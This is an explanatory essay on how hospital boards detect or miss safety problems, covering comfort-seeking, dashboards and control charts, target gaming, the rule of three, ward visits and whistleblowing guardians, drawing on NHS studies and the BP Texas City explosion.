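With an inspection due, the managers at one such hospital are anxious about its published complaints total. They begin to record milder complaints as "informal concerns", which don't count towards it. The total for November is 31. The directors who approved the change know that patients are as unhappy as before, so this comfort-seeking is meant to reassure outsiders.

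At another hospital, the board receives a paper that attributes the rise in complaints to the posters. The explanation is sensible, because people who know how to complain are more likely to do it. The directors are relieved, and one suggests thanking the complaints team for making the hospital more open, but nobody has read the letters. This is also comfort-seeking, although nobody has lied and everyone in the room believes what they have heard.

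A problem-sensing board might start with the same explanation and ask what else should be true if it were right. The posters hang on every ward, so complaints should have risen on most wards. The chair of the quality committee asks for the letters and finds that 14 of the 45 come from two surgical wards, which normally produce about three a month between them. Most of the 14 patients went home without their painkillers. A non-executive spends an evening on one of the wards and learns that the hospital pharmacy now closes at six, but the surgeons often send patients home at seven, so the nurses have been telling people to come back in the morning.

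The complaints system had filed most of these letters under "staff attitude", because the patients thought the nurses were being unhelpful. A board that saw only the category might have sent the nurses on a communication course. The useful remedy was to change the pharmacy's hours or the time of discharge.

The posters may still account for the other four extra complaints. Like the coding at Stafford, they could be a real cause that left much unexplained. If the rise had been spread evenly across the wards, the committee would have spent a day or so on the letters and had better grounds for believing its original explanation.

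### Managing impressions and believing them

The relabelled complaints fit comfort-seeking, which Dixon-Woods and colleagues defined in 2013 as "being focused on external impression management and seeking reassurance that all was well". Impression management means controlling how others, such as inspectors or newspapers, see you. Leaders can do this deliberately, knowing that the truth is worse.

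Ten years later, Dixon-Woods and Martin left impression management out of the definition of comfort-seeking in a chapter for NHS Providers' guide to governance. They kept the search for reassurance and added "undue confidence" in the available data and being unable or unwilling to look for anything that might challenge it. The board that believed in the posters wanted reassurance but was not trying to impress anyone, so it fits the later definition well and the earlier one only in part.

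The chapter also places the two behaviours on a spectrum. In an interview with THIS Institute (2023), a research institute at the University of Cambridge, Martin said that few organisations fall fully into either category. A board might worry about infections but be complacent about its maternity unit. He also said that nearly every organisation has some data it can take comfort in, and that organisations that read it selectively can end up "deluding themselves". The chapter compares such self-deception with the over-optimism that preceded the financial crisis of the late 2000s.

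Accurate figures can create undue confidence. Dixon-Woods and Martin cite the East Kent hospitals trust, which took comfort from the fact that most births ended without harm to mother or baby. The same would be true of many unsafe maternity units, because most births go well.

Stafford had both kinds of comfort-seeking. Staff were under pressure to make emergency waiting times look good to outsiders. The leaders also seem to have believed that the trust met the required standards, despite plenty of internal evidence that it did not, and Dixon-Woods and Martin attributed this belief to hubris. Motives are hard to establish from documents, but their interpretation fits the directors' shock at what relatives told them, because people are seldom shocked by something they have been hiding.

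The distinction matters most when someone has to choose a remedy. If leaders are knowingly hiding bad news, surprise inspections and penalties for false statements may work, because they make hiding it riskier. Penalties do much less to a board that believes its hospital is safe, because it doesn't think it has anything to admit. Such a board needs to see information it did not ask for and would not have chosen. Investigators do better to ask what the directors would have found if they had looked, since asking only what they knew may clear them.

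One kind of comfort-seeking can also lead to the other. In the 2013 account, leaders who concentrate on outside impressions end up with data but no intelligence. The hospital has collected what outsiders wanted, so directors who want to know how the wards are doing have nothing else to read. The board can then come to base its own view of the hospital on a report first written to satisfy a regulator.

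The maternity scheme offers some evidence of how this might happen. In its first year, 75 of 132 trusts (57%) achieved all ten safety actions, and by the sixth year 102 of 120 (85%) did. Trusts largely declare their own compliance, and a trust that falls short can lose a six- or seven-figure sum. No one whom Martin, Akdur and colleagues interviewed reported deliberate cheating, but interviewees described vague requirements, pressure to declare success and a tendency to view one's own results favourably. One local interviewee did not think people lied, but said their interpretation of the actions was "a little loose at times", so this interviewee did not take a declaration as a guarantee that a unit was safe.

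People who cheat have good reason not to tell researchers, especially when the body that runs the scheme commissioned the study and helped recruit participants. Some of the rise from 57% to 85% may also be real improvement, which interviews cannot measure. Still, optimism is enough to explain how a board could end up with a declaration that makes its maternity unit look better than it is, without anyone intending to deceive.

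The word "unable" weakens the later definition because it groups a board with late data and no analyst with one that prefers not to know. Dixon-Woods and Martin acknowledge that safety is hard to measure, that hospitals define many indicators inconsistently, and that data often arrive too late to be useful. These difficulties hinder even leaders who want to find problems, and they give others an excuse not to look. Hiring an analyst might fix a lack of information without making a reluctant board more willing to look.

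### What the study could not establish

The 2013 study's strength is its breadth, but much of its weakness comes from fitting so much into one article. The researchers combined the seven parts without a formal protocol. They discussed the material until they came closer to agreement, and they accept that others might read it somewhat differently. This is a common way to handle interviews and observations, but an outsider can't retrace the steps from a conversation on a ward to the term "comfort-seeking". The article also contains very little of the raw material. For instance, it doesn't follow even one trust from a worrying sign to a response, though the researchers refer readers to a longer report for details.

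The researchers introduced the two labels cautiously, writing that some behaviours "might be described as" problem-sensing and others as comfort-seeking. They did not count how many organisations fell into each group, so a reader cannot tell whether comfort-seeking was the habit of a handful of trusts or of most of them. Even a count from inside the hospitals would have been a weak guide to the whole of England, because those observations covered only four trusts.

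The article reports that hospitals had lower standardised mortality ratios where staff felt engaged, had their managers' support and received well-structured appraisals. These findings are correlations. Good support may help staff to keep patients alive, or something else about well-run hospitals may lead to both happier staff and fewer deaths. The mortality ratio also has the weaknesses that made it so contentious at Stafford. The researchers never scored trusts for comfort-seeking or problem-sensing, so they could not check whether patients did better under leaders who looked for weaknesses.

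Hindsight is a more basic problem, as it was for Turner's work on disasters. If the same directors had read the same papers at a hospital where nothing went wrong, an observer might have praised their calm and their trust in their staff. If observers call directors comfort-seeking partly because they know the hospital failed, the label can't explain the failure.

People in the NHS took up the terms. A national figure interviewed for *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* quoted the phrase "more problem-sensing than comfort-seeking" in describing what good boards do. This suggests that people who know boards well recognised something in the description, which is weak evidence that it is accurate. Researchers could get stronger evidence by rating how boards handle bad news before anyone knows how their patients fared, then comparing the ratings with the patients' outcomes.

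## How a safety dashboard can mislead a board

Even directors who want to find problems learn about most of them from long monthly board papers. In *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures*, Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017) examined one board paper from each of 30 randomly chosen English hospital trusts, for meetings between May 2013 and April 2014. The median paper had 148 pages and the longest had 456. Together they contained 1,488 charts, 589 of them on quality and safety. Few part-time directors can study a paper that long before a meeting, so a dashboard whose colours show which measures are on target is useful. But directors can draw the wrong conclusion from a dashboard even when every figure on it is accurate.

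### Colours that react to chance

Suppose a hospital sets a target of no more than nine patients falling a month. Its dashboard shows green for months that meet the target and red for months that miss it.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 8 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Colour | green | red | green | green | red | green | red | green | green | red | green | red |
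| Change from the month before | – | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The colour on the dashboard changes nine times in the year. After 12 patients fall in May, the managers give nurses an extra checklist to fill in every hour. Eight patients fall in June, and the board congratulates everyone. But a better month usually follows one as bad as May, whatever the managers do, just as someone who rolls a double six usually rolls lower the next time. The nurses keep filling in the checklist, but 11 patients fall in October.

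Before looking for the cause of a bad month, the board needs to know whether there is anything to explain. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in the 1920s to help factories with this question. It plots the monthly figures with a line at their average and a control limit on either side, and chance alone seldom takes a figure outside the limits. Schmidtke and colleagues recommend a simple version as the default, which sets the limits by how much the figure usually changes from one month to the next. For the falls:

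mean = 111 ÷ 12 = 9.25

average change = 28 ÷ 11 ≈ 2.55

limits = 9.25 ± (2.66 × 2.55), or about 2.5 and 16.0

Multiplying by 2.66 puts the limits about three standard deviations (a measure of how widely figures spread) from the mean. If the counts follow a bell curve and vary only by chance, about 997 months in 1,000 will fall inside the limits. All 12 months are well inside, with no long run in one direction or on one side of the mean, so the chart shows no signal and May needed no special explanation.

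That doesn't make the hospital safe, because about nine patients a month are still falling. With an average of 9.25 and a target of nine, the monthly count will keep moving above and below the target until somebody changes how the wards work. The board would learn more by asking what the year's 111 falls had in common than by asking what went wrong in May. Reacting to each month's count can make things worse. W. Edwards Deming, who popularised Shewhart's ideas, demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. When he moved the funnel after every miss to compensate, the marbles scattered more widely than when he left it alone.

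Colours can also hide real changes. Riley, Burhouse and Nicholas (2021), in *National Health Service (NHS) trust boards adopt statistical process control reporting*, describe a trust whose dashboard showed general surgery and rheumatology as equally bad on waiting times, both red with a downward arrow. Control charts of the same data showed general surgery improving and rheumatology getting significantly worse. Similarly, a green measure can get worse for months before it misses its target and anyone asks about it.

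Someone still has to decide where to put the limits. With 40 measures that follow a bell curve, limits at two standard deviations would produce about two false alarms a month, and limits at three about one every eight months. A real problem takes longer to show up with the wider limits, so the choice depends on what an unnecessary investigation costs and how much harm a missed problem could do. Schmidtke and colleagues point out that statistics can't settle this, and that the answer will differ between measures. A board might reasonably want tighter limits for deaths than for late letters, for example.

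In 2013 and 2014, few boards had the information to judge whether a change was due to chance. Only 88 of the 589 quality and safety charts gave any indication of chance, and 13 of the 30 board papers had no chart that did. Only six of the 72 control charts specified where the limits were. When the researchers redrew one trust's chart of readmissions, a December peak that had stood out proved to be within the range of chance. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, an interviewee complained that ordinary variation could send the board a red flag and alarm it.

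### Making Data Count

In November 2017 NHS Improvement, which later became part of NHS England, began offering boards a 90-minute training session called Making Data Count. Trainers showed directors their own trust's figures twice, first with colour coding and then as control charts. Riley, who designed the programme, and colleagues reviewed the first 61 participating boards. Before the training, 72% of their board papers had five control charts or fewer. Six to 12 months later, 51% had more than 25. Of the 583 participants who gave feedback, 97% agreed that the session would help them make good decisions, though people tend to be generous in feedback given right after training.

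Seven leaders at four of these trusts also gave interviews. Some said they had assumed that measures rated green or amber were safe, and were shocked to find that some needed attention. Several said their boards used to respond to a red rating by asking for more data, which could take three months to arrive and often explained nothing. The leaders were describing their own boards, and nobody observed the meetings to check their accounts.

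Riley and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether the boards would have changed anyway. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared ten trained hospitals with ten similar untrained ones, using 6,287 charts from 40 board papers. Control charts rose from 7% to 21% of all charts in the trained hospitals and from 0.6% to 1.2% in the others. One trained hospital went from none to 72%, while two had none before or after. The trained hospitals had asked for the training, so they may have been keener to change.

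Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) dealt with that problem in a randomised trial, *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*. They invited 75 hospitals that were not using the method, and 16 agreed. They randomly assigned half to immediate training and half to a waiting list, and one hospital dropped out. The use of control charts on quality and safety rose by 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 29 points in those still waiting. The untrained hospitals had probably picked up the method elsewhere, because three of them were using the programme's summary symbols. With only 15 hospitals, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit from the training or none.

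By the end of 2023, more than 169 trusts had taken the training. *Statistical process control charts for clearer data presentation*, published by NIHR ARC West Midlands, the research centre that funded the trial, reports that many hospital boards are now phasing out red, amber and green reports. None of the three evaluations measured whether patients became safer. Of the 131 notes examined in the trial, which analysts had written beside their charts, only about a quarter gave a reason for the variation, so a director may know that something has changed but still have to find out why.

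### Averages that hide one bad unit

A hospital-wide figure can hide a collapse on a single ward. Suppose 20 wards each give 500 doses of antibiotics a month, 99% of them on time. Of the hospital's 10,000 doses, 100 are late. Then one ward loses its experienced nurses, and its on-time rate drops to 79%. That ward now gives 105 doses late and the others give 95 between them, so the hospital's figure falls from 99% to 98%. If the target is 95%, the dashboard still shows green, even though about one in five doses on that ward is late.

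A board that asks for all 20 wards' figures would notice the failing ward, but it might also overreact to the smallest wards, where one or two late doses can change the percentage a lot. A funnel plot allows for this by arranging wards by the number of doses they give and drawing limits that narrow as that number grows. If 2% of doses are late on average and the limits are set at three standard deviations, a ward that gives 50 doses could have nearly 8% late before it crossed the limit, and a ward that gives 500 could have just under 4%. The failing ward, with 21% late, would be far outside either limit.

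Boards rarely saw funnel charts. Schmidtke and colleagues found 16 in the 30 board papers they examined, and 11 of those showed mortality. Directors mostly saw the other quality measures without a fair way to compare one unit with another.

The same problem affects companies with several sites. After a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, the oil company BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found a very open and trusting relationship between managers and workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. An average across the five refineries would have hidden these differences.

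### Measures of the wrong hazard

Texas City is best known for a different mistake, judging the risk of an explosion by how often workers were injured. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid at 1:04 pm, when the tower held 158 feet. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack, and at 1:20 pm the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

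The people who died were contractors working in and around trailers near the unit. They had just returned from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

The Baker panel accepted that BP had greatly improved personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, and depends on such things as the condition of pipes and whether alarms work. A company can prevent falls without testing its alarms, so progress on personal safety is little evidence of process safety. The panel concluded that BP had read its falling injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable, and that this created "a false sense of confidence".

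The way BP calculated the injury rate made it even less useful as a warning of disaster. The rate is the number of recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year:

rate = (cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

At a site with 2,000 full-time workers, employees work about four million hours a year, so 20 injuries give a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. BP counted each death the same as an injury, so an explosion that killed 15 workers would raise the rate to 1.75, as would 15 broken wrists. The official American version of the rate excluded deaths.

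More revealing information was available. In the years before the disaster, the same vent system had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had investigated them. Twenty-three workers had died at the refinery in 30 years. Audits and surveys had also identified deep-seated safety problems. Claims Journal (2007) quotes Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, as saying that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and information about process risks. The two possibilities call for different remedies, because a better dashboard would not have helped a board that received the audits and did not respond to them.

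BP's directors and the federal workplace safety regulator both watched injury rates, which were the wrong measure of the risk of a major accident. The regulator concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left it less time for places like Texas City. Nobody on BP's board was responsible for checking the company's programmes for preventing major accidents. The CSB later asked BP to use new safety indicators and to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, according to its announcement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Directors need to understand how a refinery can explode to notice when a page of good figures leaves out that risk.

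### Targets that change what is recorded

The CSB found that staff at Texas City ticked off safety requirements they had not met, so even a dashboard with the right measures would have needed its data checked. A figure of 100% of checks complete would have shown only that staff had filled in the forms.

Anyone who has to meet a target can improve the work or change the record, and changing the record is often easier. *Incentivizing performance in health care*, a review of the unintended effects of performance measures, uses the term "measure fixation" for concentrating on the target at the expense of its purpose. Staff at Stafford did this when they moved emergency patients into a side unit so that their waiting time would stop being counted.

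The extent of gaming varies between organisations, even when they face the same national time limit. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel and colleagues studied four sites over six years to examine why. *Games People Play*, a commentary on their work, describes gaming as endemic but research into how it varies as rare. A director therefore can't assume that the local figures are as reliable, or as unreliable, as a neighbouring hospital's.

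The distribution of waiting times can point to a possible problem that a percentage alone would miss. Suppose two emergency departments each see 1,000 patients and discharge or admit 950 of them within four hours. In one, patients leave at a fairly steady rate, but in the other, 200 leave in the last ten minutes before the limit. Staff in the second department may be working hard to finish on time, or they may be moving patients around and changing the recorded times. Both departments report 95%, so a director would need to see the distribution to know to ask.

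Incident counts are even easier to change, because the dashboard leaves out any incident that nobody reports. If managers in the hospital with 9.25 falls a month press wards about the target, nurses may stop reporting falls that cause no injury. If they leave out one fall in five, the recorded average drops to 7.4 and the hospital usually meets its target. After several months, a control chart might even show a significant improvement. The chart can distinguish a change from chance, but it can't show whether patients are falling less often or nurses are reporting fewer falls.

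The board could compare reported falls with a measure that doesn't depend on the reporting form, such as the number of patients who have an X-ray after a fall. If reported falls drop by a fifth but the number of broken hips stays the same, somebody should ask the nurses what changed. Fear can also reduce reporting. At the Texas City refinery, managers did not encourage workers to report safety problems, and some workers feared retaliation if they did.

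### Zero failures and the rule of three

A count of zero errors on a dashboard is reassuring, but directors easily read too much into it. Suppose a hospital checks 300 blood transfusions and finds that every patient received the right blood. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a rare error can easily be absent from 300 cases.

To find out how high the rate could be, let *p* be the chance of an error in each transfusion and *n* the number of checks. The chance that one transfusion goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask what error rate would make a perfect result so unlikely that it happened only 5% of the time:

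(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 checks, *p* is 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing three by the number of checks gives roughly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 30 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 3,000, about 0.1%.

If the hospital gives 20,000 transfusions a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 200 patients receiving the wrong blood. The real rate may be far lower, and the hospital's other safeguards may give good reason to think so, but the 300 checks can't establish that by themselves. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 30,000 checks without an error.

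The arithmetic also holds only if the 300 cases are independent and typical, and the checker would notice an error. An audit of only weekday transfusions doesn't measure the error rate on Saturday night. For the same reason, a clean set of AI test results puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations like those tested.

Refinery start-ups are too infrequent for a clean record to be strong evidence of safety. The CSB collected data on 19 start-ups of the Texas City unit. Even if all 19 had passed without an explosion, the risk could still have been about 15% each time. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident can breed complacency, and that "people can forget to be afraid". A board worried about a rare disaster learns more by counting the smaller events that could lead to it, because they happen often enough to measure.

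### The case for numbers

In most of the start-ups at Texas City, the liquid in the tower had risen too high. Operators had come to believe they could alter or ignore the procedures, and nobody investigated. People who deal with the same fault every week may stop thinking of it as a fault, so they may not mention it when asked whether anything is wrong. A monthly count of high liquid levels would have recorded the fault whether or not they still found it worrying. Outsiders were likewise alerted to problems at Stafford by its mortality ratio, while the directors thought the hospital was improving.

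Numbers also let a board compare its hospital with others, which is hard to do by walking around its own. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality* describes a 2012 survey of hospital boards in Victoria, Australia, in which virtually every respondent thought care at their own service was at least as good as at the typical one. Duckett calls this mathematically impossible, which slightly overstates the point, since many hospitals could be equally good. Still, some of those boards were very probably wrong, and they could not have found that out by visiting their own wards.

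There is some evidence that boards with good dashboards run better hospitals. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a systematic review, includes Jiang and colleagues' survey of 490 American hospitals. Hospitals whose boards used dashboards that combined internal data with national benchmarks had better scores for recommended care and lower mortality, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The survey can't establish that the dashboards were responsible, because a well-run hospital is more likely to have one.

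Staff can make control charts in Excel, and the leaders whom Riley and colleagues interviewed said their trusts had switched to them without buying software or spending more money, though some had to wait for a skilled analyst to be free. Twelve months of figures are enough to start with, since recommended minimums range from 10 to 35 points. A board can also keep its targets, which show whether performance is good enough, and use the charts to see whether it is changing.

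The best evidence that control charts can protect patients comes from two randomised trials that Schmidtke and colleagues cite. One found that using the charts reduced infections caught in hospital, and the other that it reduced harm from surgery. In both, an outside organisation produced the charts. Departments in the surgical trial, in France, also received three days of training, regular structured meetings and logbooks to complete, as Kudrna and colleagues point out. Surgeons there met to discuss what the charts showed, and adding a chart to a board's papers does not by itself create that discussion.

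## Leaders who go and listen: soft intelligence and ward visits

A control chart can show directors that something has changed on a ward, but somebody usually has to talk to the people there to find out what. In 2011 Martin and colleagues asked leaders across the NHS how they did this, in 107 interviews for the research programme on culture and behaviour. Nearly half the interviewees were clinicians who also worked as managers. Most agreed that remarks and stories were useful, though some said so only when asked. A deputy director of infection control loved dashboards but worried that they were getting so big that something would get lost. The leaders found it much harder to decide what to do with the remarks they heard.

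### What leaders did with remarks and stories

Many leaders waited until they had heard similar things from several people before acting, which the researchers call aggregation. One quality manager described collecting ten patient stories and pulling out the main themes, because nobody could act on every story separately. If six of the ten patients mentioned noise at night, three mentioned the food, and one said that a nurse had given her another patient's tablets, a summary of themes would put noise at the top and might leave out the tablets.

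Triangulation means checking a remark against another source, usually a number. If somebody complained about dirty wards, one head of patient safety would look at infection rates, or perhaps carry out an audit or a survey. This is sensible because a complaint and a rising infection rate together are better evidence than either alone. But leaders generally trusted the figures more, so they gave little weight to a complaint without a matching figure, even though a ward can be filthy for weeks before anyone catches an infection there.

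Leaders also used stories to persuade colleagues of something the figures had already shown, a practice the researchers call instrumentalization. One medical director told a meeting of senior doctors about a patient who was harmed because there was no discharge letter. Elsewhere, a clinician showed the finance director figures on how long patients stayed, then took him to stand at the end of their beds. The finance director said the numbers crossed his desk, but he now saw what they meant. A story told this way may win money for a known problem but is unlikely to reveal a new one, because the leader picked it to illustrate a point.

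Systematizing soft intelligence changes how leaders collect remarks. One trust copied an idea from a top hotel and invited randomly chosen patients to tell two executives about their care. Everyone invited came. Another gave patients a card as they left, asking for the best thing about their stay and one thing the hospital could do better. Random selection reaches people who would never complain, but a card with fixed questions gives patients no obvious place to report something odd they saw happen in the next bed. One board chair described great resistance to looking at "gossip" and said views had to come through a controlled system.

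### The warning that only one person gives

Martin and colleagues accept that all these methods are useful but object to relying on them alone. If leaders act on a concern only when many people repeat it or a metric confirms it, they will ignore the person who is right but alone in raising it. Agreement between witnesses makes an account reliable, meaning that another witness would give the same account, but the account can still be false.

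Agreement is least helpful where poor care has become normal, as high liquid levels had at Texas City. One interviewee, who worked in clinical governance, visited a relative in hospital and was appalled by the nurses' attitude, but could not say exactly what was wrong. The hospital's patient advice service reacted defensively. The interviewee suspected that people who work in such a place stop seeing any reason to blow the whistle.

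Martin and colleagues therefore value what patients, relatives and junior doctors who rotate between hospitals notice, because these newcomers haven't learned to regard local habits as normal. The researchers also want leaders to hold more conversations without a fixed list of questions. In one hospital, matrons ran "listening clinics" where older patients and their relatives could talk about anything that had gone well or badly. In another, the chief executive spent part of an open day asking former patients what had gone wrong. The researchers heard about these efforts from people who worked at the hospitals and did not test whether these conversations uncovered hazards that other methods had missed.

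Some scholars doubt that managers can use soft data at all, arguing that a manager who turns a remark into something useful for running the hospital strips out the local meaning that made it valuable. Martin and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, and it seems overstated, since a nurse's remark about a broken call bell loses little when it becomes a repair order. The objection is stronger for vague unease about a ward, which a manager may have to turn into a specific allegation before anyone will act on it.

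### Missed warnings and false alarms

Leaders have good reasons to filter what they hear. One chief executive regularly received emails from all sorts of staff saying they were worried about something. Interviewees found it hard to tell employees' normal "moans and gripes" from serious concerns, and they had too little time to follow up everything. Complaints are also a poor sample of what happens to patients, and a ward with few complaints may be worse than one with many. Many patients don't know what good care looks like, and on one ward for older people about two-thirds had some degree of dementia, so hardly any were likely to complain.

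A calculation shows what leaders give up when they wait for several people to agree. Suppose a hospital has 40 wards with 20 nurses each, and four wards have a serious hazard. Each month, each nurse on those four wards has a 5% chance of reporting the hazard. On the other 36 wards, each nurse has a 2% chance of raising a worry that turns out to be harmless. Assume the nurses decide independently whether to speak up.

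For a ward with a hazard, the same arithmetic as for the blood transfusions puts the chance of at least one report at 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance of three or more reports is only about 8%. Over the whole hospital, the monthly averages are:

| When leaders investigate a ward | Hazards found, out of 4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After one report | 2.6 | 12.0 |
| After three reports | 0.3 | 0.3 |

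Leaders who wait for three reports have almost no false alarms, but they miss more than nine hazards in ten. If the nurses spoke more freely, so that each had a 20% chance of reporting a hazard, the same leaders would find an average of 3.2 of the four, but would probably also hear more harmless worries. Waiting for agreement therefore works tolerably well where staff are outspoken, but badly where they are frightened. It also works badly in small groups, such as a five-person safety team at an AI company, which may never produce three separate reports of anything. Even three reports amount to only one observation if the nurses are repeating the same rumour.

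As with the limits on a control chart, the right balance depends on the burden of a check and the harm it would prevent if the hazard is real. A check is worth making when the chance of a hazard is greater than the burden divided by the harm. In the example, about 18% of the wards that leaders investigate after one report have a hazard. If a check takes two hours and would save 100 hours of extra nursing if there is a hazard, it is worth making whenever the chance is above 2%. If checking means closing the ward for a week, leaders could reasonably wait for more evidence.

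Leaders can avoid much of this dilemma by making the first check quick and easy. After a single remark, a matron can walk to the ward and look at the call bells. Infection rates and staff surveys can then help the hospital decide whether to spend a month on a full investigation. Triangulation does little harm when used this way, because nobody needs a supporting figure before taking the first look.

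### A trial of leaders' visits

Senior managers can try to take that first look by visiting wards. The practice, known as management by walking around, began at Hewlett-Packard, and many American and British hospitals adopted it. The early evidence was mixed. In one programme, only two of seven hospitals kept the visits going for three years. Those two reported better staff attitudes to safety, but there were no published results for the five that stopped.

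Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested the idea in a randomised field study. They selected 92 American hospitals at random, then randomly chose 24 of them to run an 18-month programme from January 2005, with the other 68 as a comparison. Random selection avoided a weakness of earlier studies, in which the hospitals that tried visits often had managers who already believed in them.

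In each round, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, visited the same work area for 30 minutes to two hours, and each watched a different person or process. An earlier trial had found that visits improved attitudes only among staff who took part in a visit, so the programme also included safety forums, which were informal meetings where staff could tell managers what worried them. Managers and staff then met to sort through the problems and decide what to do and who would be responsible. A round took about three months, and then the managers moved to another area.

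On a scale from 1 to 5, nurses rated how far they agreed with four statements that quality and safety were improving. In 56 areas with the programme, the average fell from 3.78 to 3.69. In 138 similar areas at the comparison hospitals, it stayed at about 3.8. After adjusting for hospital size, a low starting score and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme had lowered the rating by 0.17 points, with a margin of error running from almost nothing to about a third of a point. That is a small fall, equivalent to one nurse in six marking every answer a point lower, but it came after managers had spent 18 months trying to raise the rating.

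The nurses' opinions may have fallen without care getting any worse. Areas with the programme identified 19 problems on average and acted on 11, so nurses had reason to think about the eight left unaddressed. A safety officer at one hospital said that asking people about problems makes them more aware of those problems and causes resentment if nothing follows. The hospitals would not share their incident figures, so the researchers could not check whether patients were safer. Four of the 24 programme hospitals and 20 of the 68 comparison hospitals dropped out, which weakens the randomisation. However, their ratings had been similar to the others' at the start.

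Some areas did much better than others. On one ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare medicines at once. The managers watched them struggle, discussed it with staff and moved the work to a larger room. The ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In an emergency department where patients waited a long time for laboratory results, a manager spent a 30-minute safety forum getting staff to score the problems by priority. The department solved none of them, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. In another, 13 of the 22 listed problems were lapses that managers check for in audits, such as unwashed hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff". Its rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9.

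These were among the five best and five worst results. The 1,117 nurses in the first survey were spread over so many work areas that a typical score came from only a handful of people, so chance probably explains part of the swings.

Tucker and Singer also compared 24 programme areas that had rated their problems. Nurses became more positive where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones that staff could fix within 30 days. An increase of 27 percentage points in that share went with a rise of about 0.27 points in nurses' ratings. Nurses were also more positive where senior managers took responsibility for more of the problems, and an increase of 23 percentage points went with a rise of about 0.18 points. Tucker and Singer describe both gains as several times larger, but the figures in their tables don't support that. Solving more of the most serious problems made no detectable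 difference, though the areas solved 88% of these on average, so few had left many unsolved.

The results fit the idea that staff respond when they see a problem fixed quickly or a senior person take responsibility for fixing it. They fit less well with the broader view, which Tucker and Singer lean towards, that visits work when leaders solve the problems they find. The medication room fits that view, but the share of problems that an area acted on had almost no relationship with the change in its rating. Even the narrower idea is uncertain, because nobody randomly assigned areas to fix easy problems first. An area with a capable manager might do so and have happier nurses for other reasons.

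A board should be careful with the advice to start with easy problems. Moving a medication room may persuade nurses that harder problems are worth mentioning, but it could also please them while a more dangerous fault remains. Tucker and Singer think hospitals need to solve both kinds of problem, and suggest that specialist teams could work on the serious ones while ward staff deal with the small ones.

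### England's Freedom to Speak Up guardians

Executives who visit wards hear only what staff are willing to tell them in person. In February 2015 Robert Francis, who had led the Stafford inquiries, published a review of how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. He proposed that every trust should have a Freedom to Speak Up guardian whom staff could easily approach informally with a concern. Guardians are supposed to get whoever raises a concern a timely answer and to help remove whatever discourages others from speaking up.

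According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), England had 1,519 guardians in March 2026, serving 820 organisations. Guardians recorded 38,158 cases in 2024/25, up from 7,087 in 2017/18. Staff may have become more willing to speak up or had more to worry about, but there were also many more guardians to record cases.

Grievances are hard to separate from hazards in these cases. In the six months from April 2025, guardians received 18,113 cases, of which about 42% concerned inappropriate attitudes and behaviour and 17% concerned patient safety or quality. A director who looks for dangers only in the second group could miss some. If theatre nurses complain that a surgeon shouts at anyone who questions him, a guardian could reasonably record the case under behaviour. The board should still worry that a nurse who notices he is about to operate on the wrong knee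 might not speak up.

Of the people who gave feedback, 74% said they would speak up again, but only about three in ten cases had any feedback. In 475 cases (2.6%), there was a sign that someone had suffered for speaking up. These figures leave out everyone who was too frightened to contact a guardian, so they probably make the NHS look safer for whistleblowers than it is.

In the 2025 NHS staff survey, which covers many more people, 71.1% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would act on them. A board that concentrates on making staff less afraid may therefore neglect a more common obstacle, that many don't expect speaking up to achieve anything. Guardians can do little about this if they lack time. Aled Jones and colleagues, who studied more than 80 guardians, reported in 2022 that a shortage of time and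 other resources limited guardians' ability to respond to concerns and learn from the data.

Fear of speaking up also persists. In October 2026, staff told the board that runs St George's and Queen Mary's hospitals in London that colleagues who raised concerns had faced repercussions (McCarthy, 2026, *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions*). They said so in public, which suggests that some staff will confront a board directly.

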